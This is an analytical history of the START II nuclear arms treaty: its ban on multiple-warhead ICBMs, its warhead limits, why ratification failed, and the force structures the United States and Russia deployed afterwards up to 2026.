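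Russia gave way on bombers too. Its negotiators had wanted to count every point on an aircraft that could hold a weapon, which would have given American bombers very high totals. They settled for a declared number for each type of bomber and a letter of assurance from Lawrence Eagleburger, who had succeeded Baker.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. and Russia Agree on Pact to Sharply Cut Nuclear Arms* (1992) reported from Geneva that the final disputes included how much concrete Russia should pour into the silos it kept. The ministers finished negotiating on 29 December, about three weeks before Bush left office. Bush and Yeltsin signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 January 1993.

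### The limits in Articles I and II

Article I of the *START II Treaty* set two rounds of cuts. The first was due within seven years of START I's entry into force, which made the deadline December 2001. The second was due by 1 January 2003, or by the end of 2000 if the two countries agreed in time on a programme of assistance for Russia.

| Maximum warheads for each country | Phase one | Phase two |
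|---|---|---|
| All deployed missiles and bombers | 4,250 | 3,500 |
| On submarine missiles | 2,160 | 1,750 |
| On ICBMs with more than one warhead | 1,200 | 0 |
| On heavy ICBMs | 650 | 0 |

The 650 heavy ICBM warheads allowed in phase one, enough for 65 SS-18s, also counted towards the limit of 1,200 warheads on multiple-warhead ICBMs. The treaty gives 3,800 and 3,000 as the lower ends of the two overall ranges, but these figures had no legal effect.

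Article II required each country, by 2003, to eliminate every launcher for MIRVed ICBMs, including test and training launchers, or convert it for a missile with one warhead. Paragraph 9 then prohibited either country from producing, acquiring, flight-testing or deploying an ICBM with more than one warhead. The one exception was for launches into space from declared sites. The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), an official commentary, explains that the negotiators added "acquire" because Ukraine had advanced missile factories and might have sold their products.

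As under SALT II, each side could have observed any forbidden flight test by the other. The ban on flight tests would also have made an illegal stockpile less useful each year, because its owner could no longer check that ageing missiles still worked.

A complete ban is easier to verify than a limit above zero. Some SS-24s travelled on trains, and under START I American analysts had to estimate their number. Under START II they would have needed to find only one in a launcher, anywhere except a space launch site, to prove a violation. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations was more worried about missiles that would remain legal. Russia could still test submarine missiles with several warheads, and it might develop a single missile for use both at sea and on land.

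### What would have happened to each missile

The table uses the committee's printed figures for the forces of December 1994 and for those the Congressional Research Service expected under START II. The Soviet-built missiles of 1994 include some in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, which had promised to give them up.

| Missile | Number in 1994 | Warheads on each | Number under START II | Warheads on each |
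|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | 292 | 10 | 0 | – |
| SS-24 | 92 | 10 | 0 | – |
| SS-19 | 300 | 6 | 105 | 1 |
| Peacekeeper | 50 | 10 | 0 | – |
| Minuteman III | 530 | 3 | 500 | 1 |

American negotiators had wanted to be rid of the SS-18 since the 1970s. START I cut the number of SS-18s from 308 to 154, but over the same period the United States planned to reduce its own ICBM silos from 1,000 to 550, so the number of SS-18 warheads for each American silo would have fallen only from 3.1 to 2.8. Under START II, Russia had to destroy all its SS-18s, including those in storage, or use them to launch objects into space. Russia also promised to try to bring back the SS-18s in Kazakhstan and destroy them.

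Russia had to destroy 64 of the last 154 SS-18 silos and could convert the other 90. The conversion had several parts:

- Workers would pour concrete into the bottom of the silo to a depth of five metres, leaving it too short for an SS-18.
- They would fit a ring no more than 2.9 metres across near the top, too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through.
- Russia could not put any missile in the silo whose launch canister was more than 2.5 metres wide.

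American inspectors could watch the conversion and afterwards make four extra inspections a year to count warheads at these silos. The Russian defence minister, Pavel Grachev, also promised in a letter that the silos would hold only single-warhead missiles of the SS-25 type. The commentary that the U.S. Senate printed describes this as a political commitment, since the treaty limited only the width of the canister. Another weakness the committee noticed was that inspectors had no right to watch any further work to fit out the silo for Russia's new missile once the concrete and ring were in place.

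The Peacekeeper and the SS-24, the newest MIRVed ICBMs in the two countries' forces, each carried ten warheads. Removing the permitted four would have left six, so neither could be converted to a single-warhead missile by downloading. The treaty required both countries to take these missiles out of service but allowed their use as space launchers.

Reducing the Minuteman III from three warheads to one meant removing two, which was within the limit of four. The United States could therefore keep the missile and the silo and change only the front section.

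The SS-19 carried six warheads, so converting it to a single-warhead missile meant removing five. Article III therefore allowed each country to remove five warheads, instead of four, from up to 105 missiles of one existing type. The exception applied equally to both countries but was written for the SS-19. Russian negotiators had argued that without it they would have to develop an expensive new generation of single-warhead missiles. Russia had 170 SS-19s on its territory and would have lost the other 65. The 105 had to stay in silos that had held SS-19s when START I was signed, so Russia could not move them into the converted SS-18 silos.

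### Why submarine missiles could keep several warheads

The official American reason for the ban was stability, since an enemy can't target a submarine without finding it. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations assumed that about 65 percent of the warheads on American Trident submarines would survive a surprise attack, compared with 10 percent of those in silos.

Savranskaya and Blanton stress that the United States also had a large advantage at sea. The stability argument was sound, but it also protected the part of the American force that Washington valued most. A government with Russia's force might have found it less convincing, especially since Russia kept few of its submarines at sea.

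Cost was a further reason. The United States planned to have 18 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, or 432 missiles. With eight warheads on each missile they would carry 3,456, nearly twice the limit of 1,750. The commentary's solution was to remove half:

18 submarines × 24 missiles × 4 warheads = 1,728 warheads

This total of 1,728 warheads is 22 below the limit. If Bush had accepted Yeltsin's total ban, the same submarines could have carried only 432 warheads. The United States would have needed 72 submarines to deploy 1,728 warheads with one on each missile. That makes Baker's remark about expense understandable, although the United States could also have accepted a much smaller force, as Yeltsin was suggesting.

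Nine submarines with eight warheads on each missile would also have carried 1,728. Keeping 18 submarines had an advantage, because an enemy would have had twice as many to find and would have destroyed half as many warheads by sinking one. START II capped the total number of warheads on submarine missiles but let each country decide how to distribute them. By 1995 the Defense Department had decided on 14 submarines with five warheads per missile, or 1,680 in all, which raised the number on each submarine from 96 to 120. The committee worried that only eight to ten of the 14 would be at sea at any time.

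### How many warheads each side could have put back

START II relaxed most of START I's limits on downloading. It waived the ceiling of 1,250 removed warheads and the smaller ceiling of 500 for certain types, which would have allowed the removal of four warheads each from only 125 Trident missiles. It also dropped the requirement to destroy the old reentry vehicle platforms. These changes made the cuts much cheaper but also easier to reverse.

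Article III prohibited putting removed warheads back on missiles. The calculation below therefore shows how many warheads each country could have added if it had broken the treaty or withdrawn from it after the required six months' notice. It assumes that both countries had kept the old platforms and enough spare warheads.

| Missile | Change in warheads per missile | Number of missiles | Warheads added |
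|---|---|---|---|
| Trident II | 4 to 8 | 432 | 1,728 |
| Minuteman III | 1 to 3 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **United States, total** | | | **2,728** |
| SS-19 | 1 to 6 | 105 | 525 |
| **Russia, total** | | | **525** |

Russia could not have added warheads to its submarine-launched missiles because they would already have been full. The committee expected Russia to keep 120 of these missiles with ten warheads each and 128 with four each, for a total of 1,712 warheads, just under the limit.

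On these figures, the United States could have added more than five warheads for each one Russia could add, raising a force of 3,500 by almost 80 percent. The gap would have been smaller under a plan for 14 submarines with five warheads per missile, which lowers the Trident figure to 336 × 3 = 1,008. The committee also expected the United States to replace the Minuteman III's three-warhead platforms, without which the missile could not have regained its warheads quickly. If both changes had gone ahead, the American advantage would have been about two to one.

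Returning bombers to a nuclear role would have widened the gap again. The treaty allowed each country to assign up to 100 bombers to a conventional role without altering them, and to return them to a nuclear role once. The United States planned to assign its B-1Bs to a conventional role. Returning 96 of them to a nuclear role, with the 16 weapons each that the treaty documents assigned, would have added 1,536 weapons. The treaty allowed this with 90 days' notice if the country stayed under the overall limit.

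The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations called the 525 SS-19 warheads one of the treaty's most obvious opportunities for a sudden Russian build-up and urged the administration to keep the old Minuteman platforms in storage. It was reassured by the Trident and the B-1B, which would allow the United States to respond to a Russian increase of as many as 2,500 warheads. Russian planners, however, were unlikely to see 1,700 empty places on accurate American submarine missiles as only a precaution.

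### Whether the ban fell mainly on Russia

The charge is correct for ICBMs. The committee estimated that the treaty would make Russia remove about 2,500 warheads on 250 missiles that START I would have let it keep. The United States would have lost 50 Peacekeepers and kept its Minutemen. Russia would also have had to build several hundred new single-warhead missiles to reach the limit of 3,500 warheads, at a time when it had little money.

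American officials answered that the treaty had to be judged as a whole. Yeltsin made the same point at the signing, saying that the deepest cuts would affect submarine missiles and bombers on the American side and ICBMs on the Russian side (news conference following *Remarks at a State Dinner Hosted by President Boris Yeltsin of Russia*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). Bush added that he did not see it as "a one-sided treaty at all". The Congressional Research Service's projections, again from the committee's report, support them on the totals.

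| Expected warheads | US, START I | US, START II | Russia, START I | Russia, START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,444 | 500 | 2,800 | 805 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,456 | 1,680 | 2,096 | 1,712 |
| Bombers | 4,504 | 1,260 | 1,888 | 744 |
| Total | 9,404 | 3,440 | 6,784 | 3,261 |

The START I totals exceed that treaty's limit of 6,000 because START I counted many bomber weapons at a discount, which START II abolished. Under START II, the United States would have had 5,964 fewer warheads than under START I, and Russia 3,523 fewer.

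The American cuts would have been easier to reverse than the Russian ones. The United States would have removed 1,008 warheads from Trident missiles that stayed in service, 444 from Minutemen and 2,304 from B-1Bs that moved to conventional missions. Together these make up almost two thirds of the American reduction, and the United States could have reversed much of it. Russia would have made most of its cuts by scrapping missiles and retiring bombers.

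The other American argument was that the ban made both countries safer. General John Shalikashvili, Powell's successor, told the committee that attacking single-warhead missiles would use up so much of Russia's force that Russia would end up worse off. The projected numbers support this. Aiming two warheads at each of 500 Minuteman silos would take 1,000 warheads, more than the 805 Russia was expected to have on all its ICBMs, and could destroy at most 500 American warheads.

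Russia would have become somewhat safer in the same way, since it would no longer have had ten warheads in one silo. But the American Trident II could still have threatened its silos. An attack with two warheads on each of the 105 SS-19 silos and 90 converted silos would have used 390 of the 1,680 American submarine warheads, leaving 1,290. The exchange ratio would have been below 0.5.

Linton Brooks, an American arms negotiator, defended the treaty more frankly to the committee. He said a shortage of money would force Russia to reduce its forces anyway, but the cheapest way to do it was to keep the new SS-18s and SS-24s and discard the submarines and the single-warhead mobile missiles. That would produce the kind of force the United States most feared. This is a good argument for a treaty, but it also supports part of the Russian complaint, because it means START II steered Russia away from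 the force it could most easily afford.

The imbalance in uploading was easier to avoid. The theory of silo vulnerability gave a reason to treat ICBMs and submarine missiles differently, but not to let either country keep the platforms for the warheads it removed. Requiring both countries to destroy those platforms would have left the ban on MIRVed ICBMs intact and slowed any attempt to put the warheads back, at some extra cost to the United States.

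## Why the START II ban never entered into force

The United States and Russia approved different versions of START II. The US Senate approved the 1993 text on 26 January 1996, by 87 votes to 4. The Russian parliament approved an amended version in April 2000 and barred its government from completing ratification until the United States had accepted the amendment and several agreements on missile defence. The Senate never approved them. The United States left the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences on 13 June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

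The dispute over missile defence was therefore the immediate cause of the failure. But the Russian parliament had taken about five years to vote on the treaty, and a quicker vote might have brought the ban into force before that dispute became serious.

### The first delays and the Helsinki summit

START II could not enter into force before START I, which was delayed until December 1994 because Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had to ratify it. In 1995 Yeltsin sent START II to the Russian parliament, where it needed a majority in the Duma, the lower house, and then in the Federation Council.

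The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) describes how the Duma held hearings on the treaty for more than two years without scheduling a vote. The deputies responded very negatively when William Perry, the American defence secretary, addressed them in October 1996. Many were angry that NATO planned to admit countries in Central and Eastern Europe. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, argued that short-range nuclear weapons based in those countries could hit strategic targets in Russia. American officials saw no link between NATO and START II, and most thought the deputies had linked the two to gain leverage.

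Clinton and Yeltsin tried to meet the Russian objections at Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to give both countries more time and to negotiate a further treaty, START III, with a limit of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. They could not agree about NATO. Cerniello's *Duma Criticizes Helsinki Outcome; Postpones START II Discussions* reports that influential deputies accused Yeltsin of conceding too much.

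On 26 September 1997, in New York, the two governments put the Helsinki terms into a set of documents:

- A protocol to START II moved the final deadline from 1 January 2003 to 31 December 2007.
- Letters committed both sides to deactivate the missiles due for elimination by the end of 2003, by removing their warheads or taking other agreed steps.
- A memorandum, which Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also signed, recognised the four former Soviet republics as successors to the Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty.
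- Two agreed statements separated defences against long-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty limited, from defences against shorter-range missiles, which it did not.
- A further agreement provided for confidence-building measures on the shorter-range defences.

The protocol gave Russia five more years to dismantle its missiles, but under the letters it could keep them in service only one year longer than the original treaty allowed.

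The protocol's new deadline also required a second two-thirds vote in the Senate, which had consented to a treaty with a 2003 deadline. The ABM documents needed Senate approval too, because the Clinton administration had promised to seek it in exchange for votes on other treaties. In *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), who had both worked as lawyers on earlier arms agreements, predicted that Republican senators would block the documents. They expected conservatives to argue that the ABM Treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union. Approving a list of successor states would have undercut that argument.

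In September 1997, a White House official said the administration would send the documents to the Senate once Russia had ratified START II, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign START II Accords; Yeltsin Pushes for Treaty*.

### Iraq, Yugoslavia and the vote of April 2000

Yeltsin resubmitted the treaty with its protocol in April 1998. That month he also forced the Duma to accept Sergei Kiriyenko as prime minister, and many deputies retaliated by refusing to deal with his other priorities. In June the defence and foreign ministers held a meeting for deputies about the treaty. The organisers expected more than 150, but fewer than 50 came.

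By the end of November 1998, the Duma had a draft ratification law. The Communists, the largest party, postponed the December debate because there was no draft law yet on funding Russia's nuclear forces. The Duma put the treaty off again after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in mid-December. Its leaders scheduled a debate for 2 April 1999 but cancelled it after NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March over Kosovo.

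The Communists lost ground in the elections of December 1999, and Yeltsin resigned on 31 December. His successor, Vladimir Putin, made the treaty a priority. The Duma approved it on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, with 226 needed. The Federation Council followed on 19 April by 122 to 15, and Putin signed the ratification law on 4 May. According to armscontrol.ru's *What was new on START Web site* (2000), a log kept by a Moscow research centre, the Duma had closed its session to journalists and decided to vote in secret. The law is therefore a better guide to what the deputies wanted than any public record of their debate.

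### The conditions in the Russian law

FAS's *START II* (2000) contains a translation of Russia's ratification law. Article 2 lists events that would entitle Russia to withdraw, including an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the deployment of nuclear weapons in new NATO member states, and economic events that made it impossible for Russia to comply. Article 4 refers to another treaty, to be concluded by the end of 2003, that would prevent either side from rapidly adding warheads to its launchers, known as uploading. This provision was a response to the advantage in uploading that START II gave the United States.

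These articles would have mattered only after START II entered into force, which Article 9 prevented. Article 9 allowed Russia to exchange the ratification documents only after the United States had ratified START II together with the 1997 protocol and the ABM agreements.

Senior Republicans rejected this at once. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Delay Forced on US NMD Decision* (2000) quotes a spokesman for Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, as saying "we're not going to be blackmailed" into going without a national missile defence. Lott and 24 other Republican senators warned Clinton that the Senate would reject an amended ABM Treaty that limited American options on missile defence. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that the committee would not consider any arms agreement with Russia before the November elections.

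Bleek (2000), in *Russia Ratifies START II, Extension Protocol; ABM-Related Agreements Also Approved*, reported in May that Clinton had still not sent the 1997 documents to the Senate, largely because Helms had indicated that the ABM agreements would fail. The administration also had its own reason to hesitate, because it was trying to persuade Russia to change the ABM Treaty to permit a small missile defence in Alaska, which the 1997 agreements would not have allowed.

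### Approval without an exchange

START II never took effect because the United States and Russia never exchanged instruments of ratification, so it never bound either country to remove a warhead. Some reference pages say it took effect on 14 April 2000, but that is the date of the Duma's vote.

START II had some legal effect even though it never entered into force. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, explains that a country that has signed a treaty must not undermine its object, even before the treaty takes effect. Russia's declaration of 14 June 2002 ended its acceptance of this duty. The declaration was not a withdrawal, though writers often call it one, because the treaty was not in force.

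The Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II, June 13/14* (2002) reproduces the Russian statement. In the statement, Russia said that the United States had refused to ratify START II and the 1997 agreements, and that there was no longer any way to bring the treaty into force. The claim about ratification is correct only for the amended treaty, since the Senate had approved the original six years earlier. American officials blamed Russia, and one told Boese that Russia's conditions had made entry into force impossible.

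By then neither government treated the matter as urgent. George W. Bush had given notice of US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty six months earlier, and on 24 May 2002 he and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, which replaced START II in practice. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, denied that Russia was retaliating. According to Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, he said the American missile defence existed "in virtual space, not in reality". The nationalist deputy Vladimir Zhirinovsky celebrated, calling the day a "holiday" for Russia.

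### What it would have cost Russia to comply

Russian opponents of the treaty had a serious complaint about the cost of new single-warhead missiles. Rokhlin estimated in 1996 that Russia would need 500 to 700 more of them to reach the treaty's limit, and that they would cost $40 billion to $50 billion, including silos and other infrastructure. That comes to roughly $75 million per missile.

The only new ICBM available was the Topol-M (SS-27), which Russia began to deploy in the late 1990s. After the financial crisis of August 1998, deputy prime minister Yuri Maslyukov announced that Russia would produce 30 to 40 a year. PONARS Eurasia's *Nuclear Weapons and Russia's Economic Crisis* notes that this was the most cost-effective rate and compares it with the older Topol's average of 48 a year in the 1980s. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, gives much lower figures for deployment. The table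 shows how long it would take to build 600 missiles, the middle of Rokhlin's range, at each rate.

| | Missiles per year | Years to build 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Older Topol, 1980s average | 48 | 12.5 |
| Maslyukov's plan for the Topol-M | 30–40 | 15–20 |
| Topol-M deployed in 1998 and in 1999 | 10 | 60 |
| Topol-M deployed in 2000 | 6 | 100 |

The new deadline was less than eight years after Putin's signature. Even 40 missiles a year would have produced only about 300 by then, and ten a year fewer than 80. Russia deployed the silo-based version even more slowly. FAS counts 60 of those by 2013, an average of fewer than four a year.

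Russia would have faced part of this expense even without the ban, because its old missiles were wearing out and the factory that had built the SS-18 was in Ukraine. Yeltsin's officials argued that the missiles START II prohibited would reach the end of their service lives by the new deadline of 2007 anyway. But the ban ruled out the cheapest way to replace them, which was to put several warheads on each new missile. Some deputies wanted to put three on each Topol-M, so that 200 missiles could carry 600 warheads. At ten missiles a year, that would have taken 20 years, instead of the 60 needed to build 600 single-warhead missiles.

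Under the ban, Russia would have needed hundreds of new missiles just to match the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the Russian force would shrink to about 1,500 warheads by 2010 if Russia complied with the ban and could not afford replacements. Supporters of the treaty thought this decline was a reason to ratify it. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned in 1996 that without START II the Americans would keep more than 8,000 warheads and Russia would become "a second-rate nuclear power".

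A lower common limit of 1,500 warheads would have solved much of the problem, because Russia could have kept parity with far fewer new missiles. In *Statement of the Acting President of the Russian Federation*, Putin (2000) offered that number on the day of the vote. The United States held to the Helsinki range of 2,000 to 2,500 and had refused to open formal START III negotiations until Russia ratified START II. Critics feared that Russia would accept START II in the hope of a better treaty and never get one. Their fear was reasonable, because START II already gave the United States most of what it wanted.

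Cost therefore explains much of the Duma's reluctance and Russia's interest in lower limits, but less of the treaty's final failure. The deputies approved the treaty in 2000 even though Russia was building Topol-Ms at a fraction of the rate it would have needed.

### Warheads as an answer to missile defences

Several deputies argued that Russia would need MIRVs if the United States built a national missile defence. A defence has to stop each warhead separately, and adding a warhead to a missile costs much less than building another missile. If 50 Russian missiles survived an attack and the defence could stop 40 warheads, ten warheads would get through if each missile carried one, compared with 110 if each carried three.

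The argument became stronger as the Russian force shrank. Maslyukov told the Communist deputies in June 1998 that Russia might have as few as 300 warheads by 2010, and that even a limited missile defence could then cast doubt on Russia's ability to retaliate. The ABM Treaty allowed each country 100 interceptors at one site. Few deputies believed that the United States would stop at a small system once it had abandoned that limit.

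It was doubtful that Russia needed MIRVs on land to overcome the missile defence the United States then planned, though nobody could say how large a later one would be. START II allowed MIRVs on submarines, and a missile with one warhead can also carry decoys. In April 2000 a panel of American scientists reported that decoys and similar measures could defeat the planned defence. Andrei Kokoshin, a deputy who had advised Yeltsin on security, argued during the ratification debate that a few modern missiles able to penetrate a defence would deter an attack better than many ageing ones. Dvorkin, a Russian specialist, later wrote that the Topol-M's penetration aids could overcome a defence like the one the United States planned.

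Russian analysts also disagreed about whether ratification would help save the ABM Treaty. Many politicians who disliked START II came to see it as leverage, because Russia could threaten to abandon it. Sergei Rogov, a Moscow scholar, thought Washington would take ratification as a sign that Russia was ready for more concessions. He wanted a single package limiting both offensive and defensive weapons. Podvig said in April 2000 that the two sides had reached a deadlock and that START III was out of the question. Both proved right when the threat to abandon START II failed to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty.

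The Duma would accept the ban only if the ABM Treaty survived, but many of the American senators who had voted for the ban wanted that treaty to end. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1995 report, *START II Treaty*, recommended the ban while calling a national missile defence "imperative to enhance stability under START II". The committee noted that Bush and Yeltsin had endorsed cooperation on defences at the June 1992 summit where they agreed on the ban. Clinton had since ended the talks on that cooperation.

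### Party politics and lost time

The Duma's quick approval of START II once Yeltsin and the old deputies had gone is the best evidence that domestic politics had delayed the treaty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Duma Approves START II, Implications Unclear* observed that the government's case was no more compelling in April 2000 than before. In a December 1998 commentary, Alexander Pikayev, a former adviser to the Duma's defence committee, wrote that some opponents hoped rejecting the treaty would free Russia from the International Monetary Fund and its economic prescriptions. The Communist leader Gennady Zyuganov was still calling ratification "national treason" in April 2000, but by then his party could no longer stop it.

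In Washington, Helms's committee had recommended START II in 1995 but then obstructed the 1997 package. The senators objected to the ABM agreements that Russia had attached to the treaty, though their views on land-based MIRVs had not changed. Approving the agreements required two thirds of the Senate, so 34 opponents could have defeated them.

Delays made all of this worse, but some mattered more than others. If the Duma had approved the original text in 1996, the two governments could have exchanged instruments of ratification that year without further Senate approval. After September 1997 this was much harder. Even if the Duma had voted in December 1998 or April 1999, as its leaders planned, the new deadline would still have needed Senate approval. The air strikes on Iraq and Yugoslavia delayed the treaty by about 16 months, but they probably weren't the reason it never entered into force.

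Even if START II had entered into force in 1996, it might not have lasted, because Russia could have withdrawn with six months' notice when the United States left the ABM Treaty. By then, however, the original 2003 deadline would have been close, and Russia would presumably have destroyed many of its SS-18s, with no factory to build replacements.

### Whether a numerical limit would have survived

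START II also contained a numerical limit, and the Duma's ABM condition applied to the whole treaty. Fewer warheads are easier for a defence to stop, whatever missiles carry them, so a ceiling of 3,500 warheads without the ban would have raised some of the same fears. START III shows that numerical limits alone did not protect a treaty from failure. According to NTI, the two countries exchanged drafts in 2000 but never completed the negotiations, which they had tied to START II.

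The best comparison is the Moscow Treaty, which limited each country to 2,200 deployed warheads but let it arrange them as it liked. It entered into force despite the same dispute over the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. armscontrol.ru's *What was new on STAR Site* (2002) quotes a Duma statement, issued the day Russia gave up on START II, that the new treaty made it possible "to limit the damage" from the withdrawal.

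But the Moscow Treaty required very little. Both governments had already announced reductions of about the size it called for, and it added no inspections of its own. A strict numerical limit that forced one country to scrap its best missiles might have been as hard to bring into force as START II was.

Unlike a ceiling on warheads, the ban ruled out the land-based force that Russia could most easily afford, and it prohibited an inexpensive response to missile defences just as the United States was planning to build them. This made the treaty harder to ratify, so it was still not in force when the ABM dispute reached its most serious point.

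The American government had also lost interest. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had called MIRVs "the most destabilizing strategic weapons". In 2002 a State Department spokesman told reporters that President George W. Bush was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. The two countries replaced START II with a treaty that set a lower limit on warheads but did not ban multiple-warhead ICBMs.

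## What the two countries deployed without the ban

Without the START II ban, the United States and Russia made opposite choices about how many warheads to put on each ICBM. As of 2026, the United States has 400 ICBMs with one warhead each. Russia has about 324 ICBMs, most of which can carry three or ten warheads, depending on the type.

The American force therefore looks much as it would have under the ban, while the Russian force does not. The two countries also had different budgets, submarine fleets and worries about missile defence, so the difference may not be due to the loss of the treaty alone.

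### Ceilings that left the mix to each country

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 (SORT) limited only the total number of deployed warheads, to 2,200, and let each country "determine for itself the composition and structure" of its forces. New START repeated this right in 2010 with lower limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* lists the limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in all. The 800 limit included empty launchers so that neither country could keep a large stock of spare silos and tubes to fill later.

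Under these rules a country could have put 1,550 warheads on 155 missiles with ten each, but not on 1,550 missiles with one each, because the limit on launchers was 700. To use its full allowance, a country had to average at least 2.2 warheads per launcher. New START therefore encouraged both countries to put several warheads on some missiles, though it didn't specify which ones.

The two countries had used this freedom differently by September 2022, when they last declared their forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists 396 American warheads on 396 Minuteman IIIs and 981 on 220 Trident submarine missiles, or about four and a half per Trident. Counting bombers, the United States had 1,420 warheads on 659 launchers and Russia had 1,549 on 540, averages of 2.2 and 2.9 per launcher.

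Russia deployed ICBMs with several warheads throughout the life of New START. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* mistakenly states that the treaty limited ICBMs to one warhead.

### Why the United States went to single warheads

The United States began retiring the ten-warhead Peacekeeper in 2002 and finished in 2005. Congress had barred the Pentagon from doing so until START II entered into force, partly to keep pressure on the Duma, but lifted the restriction at the end of 2001. The Bush administration said it no longer needed to size American forces against Russia as the United States had against the Soviet Union. Retiring the Peacekeeper was an early step towards the lower total the administration had already announced.

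Reducing the Minuteman III to a single warhead took longer. In 2010 the Obama administration decided to leave one warhead on every missile, and the Air Force removed the last of the extra warheads in 2014. The official reason for the decision was to reduce the incentive to strike first.

No treaty in force required either step, although *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, credits arms treaties for both. The ceilings on total warheads did make single-warhead ICBMs more attractive. Putting three warheads on each of 400 Minutemen would have used 1,200 of the United States' 1,550 warheads and left 350 for submarines and bombers. With one on each, it had 1,150 left and could put most of them on submarines that an enemy couldn't find.

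The decision was also easy to reverse, as the Pentagon intended. When the Air Force cut 50 Minutemen some years earlier, a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wanted to keep the option of putting several warheads back on the missiles, and that the cut would free warheads for that purpose. The Air Force has also kept practising, flying Minuteman IIIs with three test warheads in 2023 and in November 2024, and one with two in March 2026. START II would have prohibited all these flights, although the missiles in the silos carry the same load as they would have under the treaty.

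### Russia's old missiles and new ones

After 2002 Russia kept its SS-18s and SS-19s in service and developed two new ICBMs with several warheads each. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the force as of March 2026. The table combines its figures with the START II rules.

| Missile | Number in March 2026 | Most warheads on each | Most under START II |
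|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 | about 40 | 10 | prohibited |
| SS-19 with Avangard | a small number | 1 | 1 |
| Topol-M | 78 in 2012, now falling | 1 | 1 |
| Yars | about 207 | 3 | 1 |
| Sarmat | none in service | about 10 expected | prohibited |

The SS-18s now in service are a version first deployed in 1988. A 2022 Russian television film showed that the bus has 14 places in two tiers, but Kristensen and colleagues think four of them hold decoys. They also think Russia has removed some warheads from each missile to stay within New START. The whole ICBM force could carry 1,092 warheads, but they estimate that it carries 892. If the entire difference of 200 came from the SS-18s, each would have about five.

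Russia has retired the SS-19 from its old role as a six-warhead missile, but keeps a few as boosters for Avangard, a glide vehicle that manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. These carry one warhead each, whereas the ban was aimed at missiles that carry several.

The Yars is the larger departure. It is a modified Topol-M with up to three warheads, in silo and mobile versions, and it accounts for nearly two thirds of Russian ICBMs. In 2020 the commander of the rocket forces, Sergei Karakaev, put the number of Yars missiles at about 150. Russia is now replacing its last Topol-Ms with the Yars too. If all 78 are replaced by missiles with three warheads, the force will be able to carry 156 more warheads. The replacement may take a while. Karakaev announced in December 2025 that the first regiment at Tatishchevo had gone on duty with the Yars, but satellite images from February 2026 show that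 construction had only begun at five of its silos.

The Sarmat, a new heavy missile meant to replace the SS-18 and carry about ten warheads, has a poor test record, and its two known successful flights are little evidence that it is reliable. Russia originally planned to introduce it in 2018, but it did not fly successfully until April 2022. A test in February 2023 probably failed, Russia cancelled or postponed several others, and in September 2024 a missile badly damaged its test silo at Plesetsk in northern Russia. On 12 May 2026 Russia announced a successful flight to a target area about 5,700 kilometres away, the first known success in four years.

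In March 2026, construction was well advanced at the six silos of the first Sarmat regiment, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no sign of a missile on duty. If the Sarmat eventually replaces every SS-18, the new missiles will occupy up to 46 silos and together could carry about 460 warheads.

Kristensen and colleagues attribute the Russian programme partly to a desire for prestige and for parity with the United States, and partly to a long-held belief that American missile defences will one day threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. The planned Yars-M fits the last motive closely. Each warhead would have its own small rocket stage instead of sharing a bus, so the warheads could separate earlier in flight, before a defence could destroy them together.

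### How much the ban would have changed

The better comparison is between each country's force and the one the Congressional Research Service expected it to have under START II. Comparing the United States with Russia can't isolate the ban's effect, because neither country was ever under it. The Russian estimates for 2026 are the figures above, and the American ones come from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

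| Warheads on | US, expected under START II | US, 2026 | Russia, expected under START II | Russia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 500 | 400 | 805 | 892 |
| Submarine missiles | 1,680 | 970 | 1,712 | 704 |
| Bombers | 1,260 | 300 | 744 | 200 |
| Total | 3,440 | 1,670 | 3,261 | 1,796 |

The bomber figures are not strictly comparable, because START II counted the weapons bombers could carry, while the 2026 estimates count the weapons stored at bomber bases. Even without bombers, both forces are well below the START II levels, so the ban was not needed to reduce the totals.

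Russia has slightly more ICBM warheads than it would have had under START II, but they are on 324 missiles instead of 805. The ban was supposed to prevent this concentration. If each warhead has the 0.8 chance of destroying a silo assumed earlier, and two are aimed at each silo, an attack on the 40 SS-18 silos would use 80 warheads and destroy as many as 384. An attack on the 400 Minuteman silos would also destroy 384 warheads, but it would use 800. If the SS-18s carry only five warheads each, the attack on them would destroy 192, still more than twice the number used.

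By the theory's standard, part of the Russian force is as tempting a target as ever, but that part is much smaller. All the SS-24s are gone, as are all but about 40 of the 292 SS-18s that the former Soviet force had in 1994. These were the missiles that had worried American planners most, and the ban would have eliminated them. Most were retired anyway, because they were old and there was no factory to build replacements.

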